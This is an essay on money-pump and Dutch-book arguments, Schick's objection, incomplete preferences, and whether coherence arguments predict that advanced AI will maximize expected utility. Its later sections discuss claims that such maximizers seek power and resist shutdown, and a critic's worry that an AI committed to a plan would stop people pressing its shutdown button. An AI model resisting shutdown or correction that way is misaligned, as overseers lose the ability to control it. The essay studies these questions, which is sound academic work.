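Rabinowicz takes a position between the two. He thinks resoluteness is a form of self-control that people have in different degrees, and that it is useful but not rationally required. He compares a person over time to a married couple who share their property. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B. A dealer charges the wife to swap A for B, the husband to swap B for C, and the wife again to swap C for A. The couple have lost money, though neither spouse has cyclic preferences or has done anything irrational. Rabinowicz concludes that a person who loses money through a series of separate decisions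 need not be irrational either.

Gustafsson's answer to a similar argument by Brian Hedden applies here too. The dealer profits because the husband and wife disagree. The agent in the pump has the same preferences at every step and remembers what she did earlier, so we would expect her to be able to coordinate with herself. This seems right, and it weakens the comparison between her and the couple. But it does not show that the remedy is to give up the preferences, because coordinating with herself might equally mean keeping to a plan.

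*Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) develops this into a general account of Dutch books and money pumps, on which they work only against people who decide each issue separately. A person who made one decision about the whole series of offers would not choose to pay for A. The arguments therefore support the conditional advice that someone who is going to decide issues one at a time should not have cyclic preferences. It is easy to make one decision about several bets offered at once, but it may be impossible to decide now about offers that will arrive next year. For this reason, Rabinowicz finds the arguments about choices over time more compelling. On this account, Schick's objection is stronger against Dutch books than against money pumps.

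### Have the values changed, or the outcomes?

After two swaps, Mr S holds B and refuses to pay for A. He used to prefer A to B, even at the price of a dollar. If he no longer does, his values have changed, and he has escaped by dropping part of the cycle. But he might say that his values are the same and that he is now refusing A-after-exploitation, which differs from the A he started with and which he never preferred to B. Gustafsson also finds this idea in Schick's paper.

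Davidson and his colleagues had used the same device in 1955 to defend the rule that preferences should not be cyclic. A person might reasonably prefer x to y and y to z on Monday, then z to x on Tuesday. They argued that this is not a cycle, because x on Monday and x on Tuesday are different alternatives. Mr S can likewise say that A at the start, C after one swap, B after two and A after three are four different outcomes. If he prefers each to the one before, his preferences contain no cycle, and he has paid $3 to get from the first outcome to the last.

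But anyone could use this defence, because if every difference in history makes a different outcome, no series of choices can reveal a cycle. To limit it, John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson amends the rule slightly, so that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This allows for outcomes so unlike each other that a person should neither prefer one nor be indifferent.

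The answer then depends on what it is rational to care about. Mark Machina gave the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between the children, but would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either directly. Once Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers that Abigail have it. Gustafsson accepts that this preference is reasonable, and explains it by saying that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. So the past can be part of an outcome when there is a reason to care about it.

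Gustafsson denies that Mr S has such a reason. Once Mr S holds B, he has lost the chance to keep A for free, and Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about that lost chance for its own sake. He calls it a sunk cost, a loss that nothing the agent does now can undo. Many people would disagree, since they dislike having been made fools of and would give up something to stop it going further. Gustafsson admits that his restriction goes beyond a purely formal theory of rational choice. The money pump was supposed to show that cyclic preferences are irrational without any assumption about what people may care about, but with this restriction the argument depends on one.

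The sunk-cost reply is less convincing against an agent who must decide whether to pay the fee at the first step. Suppose she refuses because she dislikes paying for what she could have kept. Gustafsson says that she can already predict that she will not keep A, so she should treat the loss of A as a cost that will be sunk. But she has lost nothing yet, and only her own later choices would stop her from keeping A.

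A recent online forum debate about money pumps discussed whether preferences concern the state of the world at a time or its whole history. On the whole-history view, a person who happily pays to go from A to C to B and back again may like that sequence, and her preferences need not be cyclic. The reply was that this leaves the argument without content, because any behaviour would then fit some preference about histories. Besides, nobody chooses between complete histories in real life.

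Defenders of the whole-history view answered that most people ignore most of the past, so pumps can still work on them. Someone who likes a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays may pay to change every Saturday and Monday, and she gets what she wants each time. But suppose that, for next Monday alone, she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. A trader in tickets for next Monday's shirt can lead her around that cycle and charge her for it, as long as she does not care how she got her ticket.

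## Does the objection weaken the case that advanced AI will maximize expected utility?

Philosophers use money pumps to argue about what is rational, but some writers on AI safety use them to predict how advanced AI will behave. In 2007 and 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that a system must act as if it were maximizing expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the idea with examples such as an agent that pays someone a cent to throw a switch and another cent to throw it back. Very capable AI will presumably not waste resources like this, so, according to the argument, it will act as an expected-utility maximizer. Many in the field expect such a maximizer to seek power and resist being shut down. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, quotes more than a dozen papers and posts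 that discuss or rely on some version of this argument.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, fit expected-utility maximization if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent |
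| Transitivity | If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z |
| Independence | If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the lottery is the same |
| Continuity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between them |

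### From the axioms to a prediction

In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales divided the argument into three premises. He called them exploitability (anyone who violates one of the axioms will accept trades that guarantee a loss), avoidance (advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way) and informativeness (knowing that an AI acts like an expected-utility maximizer helps us predict what it will do). Bales rejects all three, though he thinks weaker versions may be worth keeping.

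Exploitability fails because nobody has found a suitable argument for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but also prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. Let A− be A minus a penny, which she still prefers to B. If she holds a gamble that will almost certainly give her A but might give her C, she will swap it for A−. She will pay the same penny whether the risk of C is 10% or one in a billion. This isn't a sure loss, though it may look foolish, because she has paid to remove a risk she cares about. Bales thinks a capable AI might have such preferences, for instance if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

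As for avoidance, Bales grants that developers and market competition will push AI systems towards competence. But an exploiter would have to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. Even then, they could often cheat the AI more simply, such as by lying to it. Making all its preferences consistent would also take a lot of computation that the AI could use for something else. Company boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, even though this can give them cyclic preferences. Bales concludes that the pressure towards competence will probably bring AI closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations it often meets, but not necessarily very close.

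Schick's objection applies to arguments from exploitability, since he held that an agent can break the rules and still refuse the trades that would ruin her. Bales suspects that the exploitability arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence succeed. Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails, for a reason close to Schick's.

### Never taking less than you turned down

Thornley says that no theorem shows that any agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse, by her own standards, than another she could have chosen. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about losses. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites, is about inferior strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Several readers objected that these theorems are obviously about coherence. Thornley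 replied that people may call them what they like, but none of them supplies the premise that the argument about AI needs.

He sets Dutch books aside because they constrain only credences, but he accepts that a bookmaker can induce anyone whose credences break the laws of probability to take a losing set of bets. Schick would not grant this, since his agent, with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, would refuse the set.

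That leaves money-pump arguments, which are not theorems, because they rely on assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, so Thornley focuses on completeness.

Thornley argues that people can choose without having complete preferences, and distinguishes a gap in preferences from indifference. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one will make you prefer it. But suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and prefer neither. Adding a dollar to the egg may not make you prefer it. If it doesn't, you have a gap in your preferences.

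The money pump for completeness, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, exploits this gap. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. She starts with A and may swap it for B. If she does, she may then swap B for A−. Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she might make both and end up with A− when she could have kept A.

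She might, but nothing forces her to. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Having given up A, she will then refuse A− and keep B.

He also argues that this policy never requires her to act against a preference. He assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming, and that she can use backward induction. Suppose she turns down A to reach a second choice between B and C, and the policy rules out B because she prefers A to B. She must then take C, which would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, she would prefer A to C as well as to B. She would have foreseen this and taken A at the start, so she never faces such a choice. Thornley says the proof extends easily to trees with more outcomes.

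Thornley's post does not mention Schick, but the two escapes have the same structure. Mr S refuses a trade because of the trades he has already made, and Thornley's agent refuses one because of what she has already turned down.

An agent with gaps can follow Thornley's policy without choosing anything she likes less, but an agent with cyclic preferences can't. Suppose the agent with cyclic preferences faces the pump in which the dealer asks for his fee first, and then offers B for A and C for A. If she refuses the fee, she turns down A−. She then can't take B, because she prefers A− to B. Nor can she take C, because she has turned down B and prefers B to C. She therefore pays nothing, but at the last step the policy makes her keep A when she prefers C. Thornley's proof doesn't cover her because it assumes transitive preferences.

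Gustafsson has a stronger pump for completeness, in which the agent's preferences do compel her to lose. It relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational now doesn't depend on what was available earlier. Thornley points out that the argument about AI depends on a different assumption, that advanced AI systems will ignore the options they turned down earlier. We have little reason to expect this of a system that can remember those options and would lose money by ignoring them. Because the argument is about what AI systems will do, the long dispute about whether it is rational to stick to a plan also matters less here. Even if Gustafsson is right that an agent with cyclic preferences acts irrationally when she keeps A, an AI that reliably kept A would not lose its money.

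### Does the agent end up with complete preferences anyway?

A commenter on Thornley's post argued that an agent with a memory and gaps in its preferences will look from the outside as if its preferences were complete, at least after it has made enough choices. Thornley called this a good point and said he was still working out his view.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them. They imagine two people, John and David, choosing a pizza together. Someone offers them a series of pizzas, and they swap the one they have only if both prefer the new one.

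| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract under which each gives up his veto with a certain probability. If the probabilities are set so that the pair ends up with anchovy as often as before, the only overall change is more pepperoni and less mushroom, which both want. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these in its preferences has an incentive to complete them.

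But the pair do badly because their rule is to refuse any trade they don't positively prefer. Thornley had already noted that this rule fails when an agent could swap A for B and then B for something better than A. An agent who foresaw that anchovy would lead to pepperoni could accept the anchovy, since the gap in her preferences doesn't forbid it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their traders ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. They suggest that this could still describe a shortsighted system whose designer planned ahead for it, or whose training had the same effect. If so, a system could end up with complete preferences without ever having a reason of its own to fill its gaps. That is a serious possibility for AI, but it depends on how people train the system, and no money pump shows that it will happen.

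In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen offers a more general rule for agents with gaps in their preferences. At each choice, the agent considers the plans she now finds acceptable, excludes any to which she earlier preferred another plan in that group, and picks from the rest. Petersen proves that an agent who combines this rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when she is uncertain about future events. The proof covers some intransitive preferences but not cyclic ones.

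Petersen also denies that the agent's choices reveal complete preferences. A mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred that option all along. If options appear that the agent had never considered, her earlier choices may settle how she chooses between some options she can't compare. But Petersen proves that when her options fall into several groups that she can't compare with each other, some choices between the groups stay open.

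A critic replied that Petersen's rule only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if her preferences were complete. This matters because Thornley hopes to use gaps in preferences to design AI that lets people shut it down. The critic worries that an agent whose plan leaves the shutdown button unpressed would stop anyone from pressing it.

Both sides have a point, but on different questions. If we could return the mule to the start many times and add a little hay to the bale, a mule with a gap in its preferences would still sometimes choose one option and sometimes the other. So the gap is real, and an argument that the agent must have complete preferences is wrong. But people who need to shut down a particular AI system will be dealing with it after it has chosen a plan, and the fact that it was willing to choose another may not help them.

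Other defenders of money pumps, in online discussions, treat the agent without a memory as a deliberate simplification that helps us study systems trying to achieve something in the world. That seems fair for exploring what preferences are like. It is harder to accept in an argument that agents must change their preferences to avoid losses, because a memory may be enough to prevent those losses.

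### Maximizing the utility of a whole history

Suppose the argument succeeded and we knew that an AI would maximize expected utility. Rohin Shah (2018) argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that we could infer very little from this. A utility function can apply to whole histories of the universe. Whatever an agent does, even if it only twitches, we can assign a utility of 1 to the history in which it does exactly that and 0 to every other history, and the agent then counts as a perfect maximizer.

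This is also why Bales rejects informativeness. Even someone who pays to trade in a circle counts as a maximizer if the same thing can have different values at different times, which is how Mr S defended his swaps.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is more informative if outcomes are states of the world at a particular time. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function will be limited to such states. An online essay from May 2026 describes a trading program that gets utility from copying the most profitable trader when the trade is legal, and from making no trade when it isn't. This program maximizes utility but doesn't make illegal trades for profit.

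Thornley uses a similar point against readers who say that decision theory concerns only behaviour. An AI that pays to trade one ice cream for another until it is back with the first may stop if it cares about flavours, but it has no reason to stop if it cares about sequences of trades. Anyone who predicts that it will stop is therefore assuming something about what it values.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) argues against Shah that coherence arguments still give us some reason to expect AI to pursue goals. Bales thinks we could make the prediction informative by narrowing down which utility functions an AI might have, for example by studying how developers train it or by assuming that simple functions are more likely. Either approach could work, but would need evidence about AI systems that money pumps do not provide.

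### Coherence arguments in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses the money-pump argument. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians, Levine (2026) asks why we should expect agents to maximize expected utility. One answer is that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way around a cycle, so competition may favour agents without such preferences. Levine also notes that reinforcement learning, the main way of training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward. Levine describes the assumption that agents have unlimited computing power as a serious drawback. The argument from competition counts against cyclic preferences only if agents who have them actually pay, and it does not address gaps in preferences.

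*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values of large language models, calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. By this definition, Thornley's agent is incoherent, although she avoids the money pump. Schick used "coherent" in much the same way for credences.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that safe AI should not assume completeness. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, and the AI will wrongly treat this as irrational. Rewording the answers might also change which one they pick. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022), a commentary on Bermúdez,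 argues that extensionality, the rule that redescribing options shouldn't change preferences, assumes completeness. If so, whether an agent must satisfy extensionality may depend partly on whether her preferences can be incomplete.

Benavoli and colleagues also want AI to violate continuity. They propose that an order to shut down should take absolute priority over the AI's other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks could make up for disobeying the order. Like the agent who pays a penny to avoid any risk of C, such a system might give up some success at its other tasks to remove a tiny risk of disobeying. On Bales's account, that would not make it exploitable.
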